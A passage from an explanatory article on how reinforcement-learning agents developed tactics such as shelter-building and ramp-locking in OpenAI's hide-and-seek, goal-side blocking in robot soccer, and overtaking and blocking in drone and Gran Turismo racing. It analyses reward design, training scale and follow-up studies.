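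The researchers also tracked how far the agents moved the objects and how many they locked. During the preparation phase, box movement and locking rose as the hiders learned to build shelters. Ramp movement in the main part of the game rose when the seekers learned to use ramps. When the seekers learned box surfing, box movement rose only slightly, and the hiders responded by locking more boxes during preparation. These figures confirm that behaviour changed at these times, but the videos are needed to identify the strategies. For example, a ramp that moved ten metres could have moved toward the shelter or away from it. The reward is no better a guide, because it can stay flat while both sides improve.

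### Scale, walls and repeat experiments

The standard setup reached the fourth phase after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, in 34 hours of training. That is somewhat more than the 110 million games that the approximate timings add up to. The standard *batch size*, the amount of experience used for each small update of the network, was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. Halving it barely changed the number of games needed, but with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached the fourth phase in the games that OpenAI had allotted. Larger networks needed fewer games. VentureBeat reports that going from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, made learning 2.2 times as efficient.

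The critic also needed a view of the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what each agent could see, training with the same amount of compute never got past the third phase, so the hiders never learned to lock the ramps. A critic without information about a hidden ramp will have difficulty distinguishing a safe shelter from an unsafe one, even though agents can be rewarded for locking the ramp without knowing where it is.

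Variety in the arena mattered as well. The team kept the batch size the same and removed one source of randomness after another:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
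| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference to the phases as long as there were walls. Without walls, the number of phases dropped to four, or to two if each side had only one agent. In most of the two-phase runs, the lone hider ran away holding a box in front of it as a shield. This is probably because one box can close a doorway, while a shelter in the open needs several boxes and more time than one hider has.

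Other groups have reproduced the first four phases. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for training on thousands of processors, used the same arena, network and training settings as OpenAI and reached ramp defence up to five times as fast. The other systems its developers tried couldn't handle training at this scale. When the developers doubled the area of the arena without giving the hiders more time, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps with the same computing power.

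Two other projects used a simpler arena with a single room in one corner. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports all four phases in a single training run, in which a teacher algorithm chose the environments. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), the agents needed half as much experience as in ordinary self-play, because many practice games started from positions where the critic's estimates were still changing or uncertain. In the shelter-building phase, these games often started with the hiders inside the room, where they only had to block the doorway with a box. In the original training, agents evidently spent much of their time reaching situations like this by chance.

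*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is a looser replication than its title suggests, because it raised the difficulty through four preset levels, whereas in the original the difficulty was meant to rise as the opponents improved. None of these projects reports box surfing, so the evidence for the last two phases still comes mainly from OpenAI's three training runs.

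### Did the designers make these tactics inevitable?

An obvious objection is that the designers strongly encouraged barricades by supplying the locks and the head start. The table above supports it, since removing the walls alone eliminated most of the phases.

The history of the arena also supports this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes early versions that had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward away from the seekers forever, hidden behind it, so they always won. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. If they had left it open, the hiders might never have built shelters for the seekers to break into.

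The designers can fairly reply that they didn't directly reward these tactics, and a comparison supports them. Baker and colleagues trained other agents in a similar arena and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely visited, a method called *count-based exploration*. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the researchers counted only box positions, but much less when they counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. OpenAI describes the movement as seemingly undirected. The agents built no shelters in either case, so having boxes to move is not enough to produce a barricade.

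Hiders also found a defence when they couldn't lock the ramps. In OpenAI's own version of the single-room arena, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps, hiders learned to drag the ramp into the room with them and then block the doors. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders in the main arena sometimes pushed a ramp into the corner at just the right angle, and a flaw in the simulated physics let it pass through the wall and out of the game.

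The best evidence for the designers' side is a game whose outcome they predicted wrongly. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food over the middle of an arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting it, and penalized the hiders equally. The three hiders had seven long boxes and 100 steps to prepare, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. When the two had finished, the third quickly fetched a box to help wall the seekers in, without blocking its teammates' way out.

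The researchers call this tactic completely surprising. They hadn't specified it, but the game they built made it very effective. It depends on the preparation phase they included, during which the seekers can't resist being pushed.

The hide-and-seek agents learned the manoeuvre "without explicit design" in the sense that no reward described it, but competition alone did not produce it. Baker and colleagues don't claim that it did. They say that the number of possible strategies in their arena is limited and that the agents would probably not get beyond the six phases. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, saw no groundbreaking methods in the work and asked whether anyone should be surprised after similar successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

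### Locking the ramps: forecast or habit

The hider locks the ramp before the seekers have done anything, so it can't be reacting to them or inferring what those particular seekers intend. If it is predicting anything, it is predicting how seekers behave in general, and it starts every game with that prediction.

Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any forecast. Suppose that a seeker would otherwise climb into the shelter at step 150 and keep the hiders in view until the end. The hiders would then lose 1 point at each of the last 90 steps instead of gaining 1, a difference of 180 points. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so for a hider that locks the ramp at step 20, preventing this is worth

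2 × (0.998¹³⁰ + 0.998¹³¹ + … + 0.998²¹⁹) ≈ 127 points.

With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be worth only about 32 points, so the higher factor the designers chose gave the hiders a strong reason to act more than a hundred steps ahead. The trained hider can lock ramps whenever it finds them loose during preparation, without looking ahead itself, like the defender that steps into the path of a shot.

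The order in which the strategies appeared also suggests that the hiders did not foresee new attacks. Although they block in advance within each game, they always learned a defence after the seekers had learned the attack. They left the ramps alone until the seekers had started climbing them, and they left spare boxes unlocked for hundreds of millions of games, until the seekers had started surfing. They then took nearly 80 million more games to respond. A hider that could work out what a seeker might do with a locked ramp and a loose box would have had good reason to lock the box sooner.

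The habit is at least flexible. Baker and colleagues trained the agents with only two ramps, then tested them in arenas with three or four. The hiders' reward dropped only gradually, as it did with more boxes and with teams of four to six hiders, so they had evidently not memorised a fixed sequence of movements. But these changes mostly call for more of the same behaviour. A more telling test would make the ramps useless, perhaps by making them too low to climb from, and check whether the hiders still spend their limited time locking them. The team reports no such test.

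The researchers tested whether the agents could use their skills on other tasks. They reset the trained network's final layer and trained the network further on four new tasks. For a fifth task, which involved counting, they froze the network and trained only a small addition that read the answer from the network's memory. They compared the results with those of a network that started from scratch and one that had first trained with count-based exploration.

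| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Watch boxes disappear behind walls and count how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration network |
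| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The most striking result is that agents that had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games had no head start in building one around a cylinder. OpenAI comments that the agents can clearly move objects precisely enough to build a shelter in hide-and-seek, but can't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are entangled and therefore hard to adapt. Resetting the final layer may also have made the test harder than it looks, because that layer turns the network's internal representations into actions.

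The researchers repeated the tests with networks from each of the six phases. At locking a box and returning, the network from the sixth phase did 20% better than the one from the first, which suggests that the agents' memory for places had improved. On the two building tasks, the network from the first phase, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. It was also by far the best at counting hidden boxes, an ability the later networks lost. This suggests that the agents were not getting better at keeping track of things they couldn't see, which a hider would need to do to forecast where the seekers will go.

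Igor Mordatch, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear whether the agents organised their knowledge as humans do. In the same article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to copy evolution, which fits animals to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. The results of the transfer tests fit the comparison with evolution better. Locking the ramps is like a squirrel storing nuts, which prepares it for winter even if it has never lived through one.

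A seeker can also be built to predict what its opponent will do. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a small wheeled robot plays hide-and-seek using a list of strategies its opponent might be following. During the game, it has to infer which one the opponent has chosen from the little it can see. Its estimate can change from moment to moment, for reasons its designers can inspect. The OpenAI agents might have learned something similar in their memory, but nobody has shown that they did.

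### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao et al., 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that had learned what ramps were for before they started playing. Each agent was a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a vast amount of general data. One hider prepared the arena, and then one seeker took its turn. The agents saw only generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker separately reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote down lessons they could read in later rounds.

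The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, after at most 50. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. Chi and colleagues warn against comparing their efficiency directly, because the older agents started from random weights and had to learn everything, including how objects move. The newer agents already had general knowledge about tools and only needed to learn how to apply it in this arena. Their training data may also have included accounts of the widely reported OpenAI experiment, which would have described the first few strategies.

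One episode comes closer to the problem-solving that Toussaint had in mind. A seeker carried a ramp to a wall, jumped and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. It corrected its plan after a single failure, whereas the 2019 agents changed their behaviour over millions of games. But the seeker was correcting a mistake about distance, not responding to an opponent. Chi and colleagues don't describe any hider that locked or removed the ramp before a seeker could use it, so their results don't yet show whether general knowledge would let a hider prepare for an attack it has never faced.

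## Robot soccer: defending the line between ball and goal

Unlike the hiders, who could build their defences while the seekers stood still, a soccer player has to keep choosing between going for the ball and covering its own goal. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots to play one against one. When the opponent had the ball, the trained agent walked to the line between the ball and its own goal before going for the ball, although the reward had no term for this manoeuvre.

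Bansal and colleagues judged their humanoids' blocking by watching them play. Haarnoja's team, at Google DeepMind, repeatedly staged a blocking situation and compared it with one in which the opponent was away from the ball. This is therefore the best-controlled example of learned blocking so far, though the opponent never moved in these tests.

The players are Robotis OP3 robots, which stand 51 cm tall, weigh 3.5 kg and have 20 powered joints. Their pitch is 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with ramps around the edge that roll the ball back into play. Fourteen cameras track the robots and the ball and supply their positions to the policy, which sets a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. A training game ends with the first goal or after 50 seconds.

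### Two skills, then self-play

Haarnoja and colleagues first trained two policies in simulation. One learned to get up from the ground, guided by three key poses from the robot's pre-programmed get-up routine. The other learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Training did not penalize the scoring policy for conceding goals, so it had no incentive to defend.

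They then trained a new policy on the full game, and had it imitate the other two at the start. This imitation is called *distillation*. While the robot is upright, training tries to increase

(1 − λ)·Q − λ·D.

Q is the critic's estimate of the return, and D measures how much the new policy's actions differ from the scoring policy's, or from the get-up policy's when the robot is on the ground. The weight λ moves toward 1 while the estimated return is below a set threshold and toward 0 once it is above. The new policy therefore starts by copying the two skills and ends by learning from reward alone, so it can change the skills it copied.

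The soccer policy trained against copies of itself saved during the first quarter of its training so far, plus an untrained policy. The Sumo humanoids, by contrast, did best when trained against opponents from the more recent half of their history. In soccer, drawing on all the saved copies made training unstable and produced a worse player. Perhaps early copies worked in soccer because the policy could imitate a working scorer from the start, so even its early versions could compete with it. With this choice of opponents, the finished policy had only trained against much earlier versions of itself.

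The agent still coped well with other opponents in simulation. The team tested it in 100 matches against each of six policies that had been trained in various ways, and it did slightly better than policies that had trained directly against those six. However, one of the six was a finished agent from the team's own method, so not all of the opponents were unfamiliar.

Without the two initial skills, training failed in two ways. Policies rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. Policies trained with the full reward, which penalised lying on the ground, learned to get up but then stood still. They never learned to walk around or score, despite extra rewards for moving forward and toward the ball.

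The three training runs took 240 hours in total and covered about two and a half years of simulated time. The team then put the finished policy on the real robots with no further training, which is called *zero-shot transfer*. To prepare the policy for this, they had varied the floor's friction, the delays in the observations and the weight on the robot's torso, and had pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds. Policies trained without these disturbances fell over every step or two on the real robot. In one test, the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch.

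### What the designers rewarded

These are the reward terms for the scoring skill and for the full game. Apart from the rewards for goals, they apply at every step, so 40 times a second:

| Term | Scoring skill | Full game | Involves the opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1,000 | +1,000 | Only as an obstacle |
| Conceding a goal | 0 | −1,000 | Yes |
| Moving toward the ball, per metre a second | +0.05 | +0.05 | No |
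| Moving forward, per metre a second | +0.1 | +0.1 | No |
| Moving toward the opponent when within 1 metre of it (interference) | up to −1 | up to −1 | Yes |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal penalty area | none | −0.5 | No |
| Staying upright | up to +0.015 | up to +0.02 | No |
| Twisting force at the knees, per unit | −0.01 | −0.01 | No |

The get-up policy had a separate reward for matching a target pose. The reward terms for posture and knee force were mainly meant to stop the real robots from falling and breaking their gears. The penalty for entering the goal area presumably also stopped the agent from defending by standing in its own goal.

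No term rewards standing between the ball and the goal, but the penalty for conceding makes it worthwhile. The team used a discount factor of 0.99, so a goal conceded in two seconds costs

1,000 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 448 points.

Conceding a goal ten seconds from now loses the agent only about 18 points, so it has a strong reason to cover a shot that is a few seconds away but little reason to prepare for a later attack. Walking toward the ball at 0.57 metres a second, the speed the team measured on the real robot, earns about 1 point a second from the ball term, which is far too little to make leaving its defensive position worthwhile. The main disadvantage of covering the goal is that it delays the agent's own shot.

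The interference penalty makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that walks straight at an opponent less than a metre away loses 40 points a second. The team added this penalty to discourage fouls, but it also gives the agent a second reason not to charge straight at an opponent that has the ball without doing something else first. However, the penalty doesn't favour the goal side over any other, so it can't explain on its own why the agent moves to that side.

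Retraining the agent without the interference penalty and repeating the test could separate the two influences. Haarnoja and colleagues tried removing only two other reward terms, those for moving forward and for approaching the ball. The scoring skill couldn't be learned at all without the reward for moving forward, while removing the reward for approaching the ball made the full agent only slightly worse.

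### Set pieces with a motionless opponent

A *set piece* is a short test that starts from a fixed position. The researchers ran three kinds that tested the agent's response to its opponent, each with a control in which they moved the opponent elsewhere:

| Starting position | What the agent did | What it did in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the ball (simulation) | Went to the line between ball and own goal, then turned toward the ball, in 10 trials | Went straight to the ball in 10 trials |
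| Opponent stands halfway between agent and ball (real robots) | Walked around the opponent in all 10 trials and scored in 9 | Went straight to the ball in 14 trials and scored in 13 |
| Opponent has the ball and agent is in a defensive position | Took about 30 short steps, on average over 10 trials | Took about 20 longer steps, on average over 10 trials |

The test with the opponent on the ball is the most important because it shows that the opponent's position changed what the agent did. An agent that always approached the ball by way of its own goal, or that responded only to the ball, would have behaved the same way in the control. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that their agent learned this defensive move by optimising its reward, whereas some teams in RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, program it by hand.

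Walking around an opponent is weaker evidence of tactics. A robot heading for the ball would have to go around any large object in its way, and the interference penalty also discourages it from getting close to an opponent. With so few trials, the scoring rates of 90% and 93% are too close to show whether the obstacle made scoring harder. Still, the real robot coped well with an opponent in its path.

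The short steps resemble those of human defenders, who avoid long strides so that they can change direction quickly. The interference penalty is an unlikely cause, because it depends on the direction of movement and not on speed, so moving slowly near the opponent would only prolong it. Haarnoja and colleagues say the reason is unclear, and suggest that the agent may be taking extra care to stay on the path between ball and goal. Their opponent never tried to get past the agent, so we can't tell from this test whether shorter steps helped it react.

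### The value of standing in the way

The researchers also mapped how highly the critic had learned to rate each position on the pitch. They gave it artificial observations that varied the agent's position while keeping the ball and the opponent in place. Researchers have drawn similar maps for racing drones.

When the opponent was far from the ball, the estimates were highest where the agent could shoot. They were low around the opponent, which the team attributes to the interference penalty. When the opponent was close to the ball, ridges of high value appeared where the agent would block a shot. An agent that kept moving toward higher values would follow a curved path onto this defensive line, as the agent in the set piece did.

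As in the example of a defender facing an open goal, positions between the ball and the goal are valuable before anyone has kicked the ball. The threat of conceding explains the ridges better than the interference penalty does, because the penalty makes positions near the opponent worse without singling out those between the ball and the goal.

Another map shows the effect of blocking when the agent is attacking. The researchers placed the ball just in front of the agent and moved the opponent around the pitch. The critic's estimate was much lower when the opponent stood between the ball and the target goal, so the critic had evidently learned that either player can benefit from blocking.

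However, the maps don't show how the policy chooses its actions, because the robot plays without the critic. The critic also received a number identifying the current opponent, because the value of a situation depends on who is playing. The policy did not, so it had to use the same strategy against every opponent.

### Does the agent understand the game?

Haarnoja and colleagues write that their agent "developed a basic strategic understanding of the game". The word "basic" makes this hard to dispute, but an agent following a simple rule would choose the same path: if the opponent is at the ball, it first gets between the ball and its own goal, and otherwise it goes straight to the ball. It would need only the positions of the ball and its goal to find the line between them, and would use the opponent's position just to decide whether to go there.

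A player that followed this rule would defend quite sensibly without predicting anything about its particular opponent. The set pieces can't show whether the agent is following the rule or predicting, because the opponents in them stood still. Nobody took a shot, so the tests show where the agent goes but not how many shots it would have stopped.

The policy's observations set a firmer limit on how well it can anticipate a shot. At each step, it receives two numbers for the opponent's position and two for its velocity, but nothing about the opponent's posture or the direction it faces. The policy therefore can't detect a leg swinging back before a kick. An opponent lying beside the ball would produce the same observations as one standing there ready to shoot.

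The velocity allows a short forecast, since an opponent moving left will probably be farther left half a second later. But the policy has no memory of what the opponent did before. It receives its own joint readings from the last five steps, which cover an eighth of a second, and only the current readings for the opponent and the ball. It therefore can't learn an opponent's habits during play, even if that opponent has shot to the left ten times in a row. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that a full history might help the agent adapt in subtler ways.

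There is better evidence that the agent anticipates the ball than that it anticipates its opponent. It can kick a moving ball, and the team found that agents anticipated the ball's movement better with longer training. But predicting a rolling ball differs from predicting an opponent, because the ball obeys the same physics whoever kicked it. A useful next test would change the opponent's velocity but not the positions, and check whether the agent moves to cover where the opponent is going.

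Having so little information about the opponent may also protect the robot. The adversary in You Shall Not Pass made the runner fall by contorting its own limbs, but this soccer policy received no information about an opponent's posture. An opponent could still confuse the robot by standing or moving somewhere unusual, as the simulated human did to the box-carrying robots.

### What simulated teams had already learned

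Two earlier studies of simulated soccer measured more directly how much opponents influence a trained player. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) had teams of two play with simple bodies, each a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. The players could hit the ball but passed through each other, so they could block only the ball.

The researchers changed one part of what a player observed, such as an opponent's position, and measured how much the probabilities of its actions changed. The ball's position had a large effect from early in training. The other players began to matter more after about 5 billion steps, when the agents stopped simply chasing the ball. Even then, moving a teammate usually changed a player's choices more than moving either opponent did. A player must respond to an opponent to block it, and this response developed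 late.

Defending developed late for another reason. The team trained 32 agents together and occasionally replaced weaker agents with modified copies of stronger ones. The modifications included changes to the reward weights, so success in matches helped determine how heavily an agent was penalized for conceding. Across the population, the penalty for conceding at first fell toward zero, and it rose again only toward the end of training. The agents learned to score before they learned to defend. Haarnoja and colleagues later built the same order into their training by hand, with no penalty for conceding while the robot learned to score.

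Better attacks made existing defences less effective. In one staged test, a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on one side. After 5 billion training steps, the opponents made 90 to 100 interceptions per 100 games, and the player completed at most 31 passes. After 80 billion steps, interceptions had fallen to between 24 and 27, and completed passes had risen to between 56 and 76. The player first tried to dribble through the defence and later learned to pass around it.

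Liu and colleagues played their trained teams against each other and found a cycle like the one in the penalty game. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. B had the highest chess-style rating in the tournament, so it was expected to beat A.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used more realistic bodies than the earlier study. Its players were humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements, again in teams of two. They first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally trained by playing matches for six weeks. Like the earlier players, they chased the ball together before they learned to divide the work and take up defensive positions.

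The players that performed better also tended to be better at predicting what their opponents and teammates would do. This is more direct evidence of anticipation than Haarnoja and colleagues have for their robots. However, it is a correlation, and longer training may improve prediction and win rate for separate reasons. Haarnoja and colleagues also tried two-against-two games. Their agent learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate, but it moved less nimbly than in the one-against-one game.

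### Finding the ball and the opponent with a camera

A robot that relies on its own camera needs memory, because the ball and the opponent are often out of view. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained the same OP3 robots to play using only their head cameras and body sensors. The policy received images of 40 by 30 pixels. To make the simulated images realistic, the team built four models of the real room from photographs and added the ball and the opponent to them.

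The two training stages and the reward stayed the same. The agent still learned to look around for the ball, follow it with its head and place itself where it could stop the opponent from scoring. As Tirumala and colleagues stress, they added no reward for finding the ball. But they kept the reward for moving toward it, which a robot can hardly collect reliably without knowing where the ball is. Scoring gives an even stronger reason to look. No part of the reward was specifically for turning the head or scanning the pitch, so these behaviours did emerge in the usual sense.

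The evidence for blocking is weaker than in the original study because it comes from watching simulated games, not from a staged test comparing an opponent on the ball with one elsewhere. To test what information the policy held about its surroundings, the team froze its network and trained small additions to read the positions of the agent, the ball and the opponent from its internal numbers. The estimates for the ball were very accurate, even after the agent had kicked it out of view. The estimates for the opponent were less accurate, which is a weakness in defending because a defender must track whether the opponent has reached the ball.

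The camera lets the agent roughly see the opponent's body, information the original policy lacked, so the agent might learn to react to a swinging leg. An opponent might also mislead it more easily with an odd posture, though images this small leave little detail to exploit.

The policy's memory could also let it learn from the opponent's past actions, but probably only recent ones. The team trained the policy on sequences of 145 steps, or about 3.6 seconds of play. That is long enough to remember where an opponent was before it left the camera's view. Learning that an opponent usually shoots left would require remembering several attacks, and training on such short sequences did little to directly teach the network to remember that far back.

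Memory doesn't automatically make a player better against unfamiliar opponents, either. In the 2019 simulations, policies with memory seemed to do slightly worse than policies without it when both trained with a critic that had memory. Liu and colleagues suspected that the players had learned to recognise habits in their own population that the test opponents didn't share.

The robot using its own camera walked and kicked about as well as the earlier version, which relied on outside cameras. It turned more slowly, probably because it didn't know at first that the ball was behind it. In tests with a motionless opponent, it scored 86% of the time in simulation, compared with 82% for the earlier version. On the real pitch, it scored in 40% of 20 attempts, compared with 58% for the earlier version. Changes in lighting and blurred images may account for part of the drop.

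### Humanoid soccer in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work has focused on controlling the ball. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes the move to training a single policy for the whole game as a major shift, but still considers robust, vision-driven soccer in the real world an open challenge. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) trains one policy for moving, dribbling, trapping and kicking on a real humanoid. These skills also matter for defending, because a robot must reach the right spot in time to block the ball, but they don't show whether the robot can tell where that spot is.

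Designed tactics also remain successful. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind B-Human, a German team that won several competitions in the new Humanoid Soccer League in 2026. The team plays regular matches with three or five robots a side and has played demonstration matches with eleven. It designed an architecture for its robots' behaviour using ideas from leagues that have long used eleven players. Haarnoja and colleagues' agent learned a defensive move that other teams had programmed by hand, and they cited B-Human's 2019 system as an example. Their one-against-one game has much simpler rules than these competitions, so their results don't show whether learned or designed tactics make a better team.

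In *Physical Self-Play* (23 September 2026), the robotics company Skild AI reports that a humanoid learned soccer by playing recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years. This is more than fifty times the simulated experience of DeepMind's robots. According to the company, the policy's only objective was to score, and it learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle because these skills helped it score. Skild AI then transferred the policy to a real robot, which played a match.

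If the objective really was that simple, something else must have helped the policy avoid the fate of DeepMind's agents rewarded only for goals, which learned to roll around on the ground. Pretraining may have helped. Skild AI began with S1, a large model that had already learned from human videos and robots under human control, among other data. But the company says that the policy could barely walk in its first simulated months, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. If the videos included any soccer, they may also have shown people tackling and shielding the ball, which would make these behaviours less clearly a product of self-play.

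The behaviours Skild AI lists also fit an objective based on scoring. Tackling and shielding help a player win or keep the ball, which it needs to score. Covering the goal mainly prevents the other side from scoring, and the company doesn't say whether the policy was penalised for conceding. Skild AI claims these behaviours emerged, but it gives no match statistics or control trials and reports no test of whether the robot responds to what its opponent is about to do.

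## Drone and car racing: overtaking, blocking and yielding

Once a soccer robot is between the ball and its goal, it can stay there, but a racer that moves across to block a rival has to keep going, often on a slower line, and a collision can end the race for both of them. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the reward for being ahead is large enough compared with the rewards for speed and staying intact. Designers of racing agents have weighted these rewards very differently. Drones rewarded mostly for being first have forced a follower into the frame of a gate, while drones rewarded mostly for speed mainly learned to overtake and keep clear.

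### Gran Turismo Sophy: rewards aimed at tactics

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that raced some of the world's best players of a PlayStation driving game. Unlike the drones' designers, Sophy's designers aimed much of the training at particular tactics.

Sophy's main reward was for progress along the track. With that reward alone, Sophy could learn to follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a collision. The designers therefore added a passing bonus, which applied to rivals up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Sophy earned reward in proportion to the ground it gained on each of these cars, and lost reward at the same rate when a car gained ground on it. No term rewarded Sophy for moving into a rival's path, but according to Wurman and colleagues,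 the penalty for losing ground encouraged defensive play.

Sophy's developers also penalised every collision, whoever was at fault. They added penalties for hitting the car in front and, on the fastest track, for contact that looked unsporting. Without some of these penalties, Sophy became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it far too unsportsmanlike.

An agent can practise some tactics only when an opponent happens to create the opportunity. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind a rival on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come only a few times in a race, and if the rival always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. Sophy's developers asked a retired competitive player to identify the pivotal situations on each track, and used simple scripted drivers to make sure that Sophy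 met rivals on both sides.

A team of four human players beat four copies of Sophy 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After changes to the network, the training and the opponents, Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. Wurman and colleagues saw it block opponents and disrupt the slipstream for a car behind, but they counted only its passes.

One referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* objected to how much human guidance had gone into developing Sophy, from the reward terms to the choice of which trained version would race. Another pointed out that Sophy was so much faster than the humans on two of the tracks that it hardly needed to be good at passing, because it stayed in front once it got there. The same referee noted that when Sophy tried to pass at the end of a straight, which put it on the outside of the next corner, Tomoaki Yamanaka defended successfully by braking early and taking the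 inside. The published paper acknowledges a similar weakness. Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, which sometimes leaves its rival enough room to pass it back.

Sophy received the exact position and speed of every nearby car. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, replaced this information with a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and readings of the car's own motion. They kept the passing reward and the collision penalties, and made each metre gained on a nearby rival worth three times as much as a metre of progress. Their agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers. Starting from last place, it consistently beat 19 of them, usually by a larger margin than a champion player managed against the same cars. It has not raced top human players directly.

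When Lee and colleagues removed the network's memory, the agent couldn't overtake any cars. A single image doesn't show how fast a rival is moving, so the agent evidently needed earlier images to estimate the rival's speed. Even with memory, the agent was poorly equipped to learn blocking. The researchers had masked its rear-view mirror, so its only information about a car behind it came from its memory of having passed one.

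### A reward for being first

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, dropped both the progress reward and the passing bonus. They trained two simulated drones to race through a series of gates with these rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while in the lead | +10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | +5 |
| Completing a lap first | +50 |
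| Crashing out of the race | −2 |
| Being in contact without crashing out, per step | −0.1 |
| Commanding fast rotations | Small penalty that grows with the square of the rate |

On a track with six gates, a drone that leads throughout a lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points before penalties, while the drone behind it earns 30. The reward has no direct term for speed, so a drone has to be fast only because its rival is and because later rewards are discounted. Holding up the rival can therefore be as useful as outrunning it.

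Pasumarti and colleagues call this reward *sparse* because a drone receives points only at gates. The usual alternative is a *dense* reward, which the drone receives at every step and which equals how much closer it has just moved to the next gate. Even the sparse reward is not only for winning, since a drone with no rival still earns points at each gate and can learn the route from them.

They trained four policies to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of having a rival. Two trained alone, one with the dense reward and one with the sparse reward. The other two each trained against a second drone, and the dense version of these also got a bonus for gaining on its rival, much like Sophy's. The researchers first tested the two solo policies in simulation, giving each 50 attempts to fly three laps of every track. These are the average lap times and the share of attempts that succeeded:

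| Track | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | No completed lap, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex track | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | No completed lap, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

The dense reward produces faster flying on an open track but fails completely when there are obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that obstacles force a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, which the dense reward discourages.

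If a drone gains a point for each metre it moves closer to the gate and loses one for each metre it moves away, a detour earns the same total as a direct flight, apart from discounting. Suppose the gate is 3 metres away and the way around an obstacle first takes the drone out to 4 metres. The drone loses 1 point on the way out and gains 4 on the way in, for a total of 3, the same as if it had flown straight there. The detour is still hard to discover, because a drone that tries the first half and then hits something has only lost points. Training then makes that first half less likely, and the drone may never find out what the second half was worth.

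The sparse reward was enough for a drone training alone to learn the figure of eight with obstacles. On the complex track with obstacles, a drone trained alone managed only a few isolated laps, while one trained against a rival flew successfully. Both had the same reward, so the rival made the difference. Perhaps when one drone finds a way around an obstacle, the other is under pressure to find one too, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

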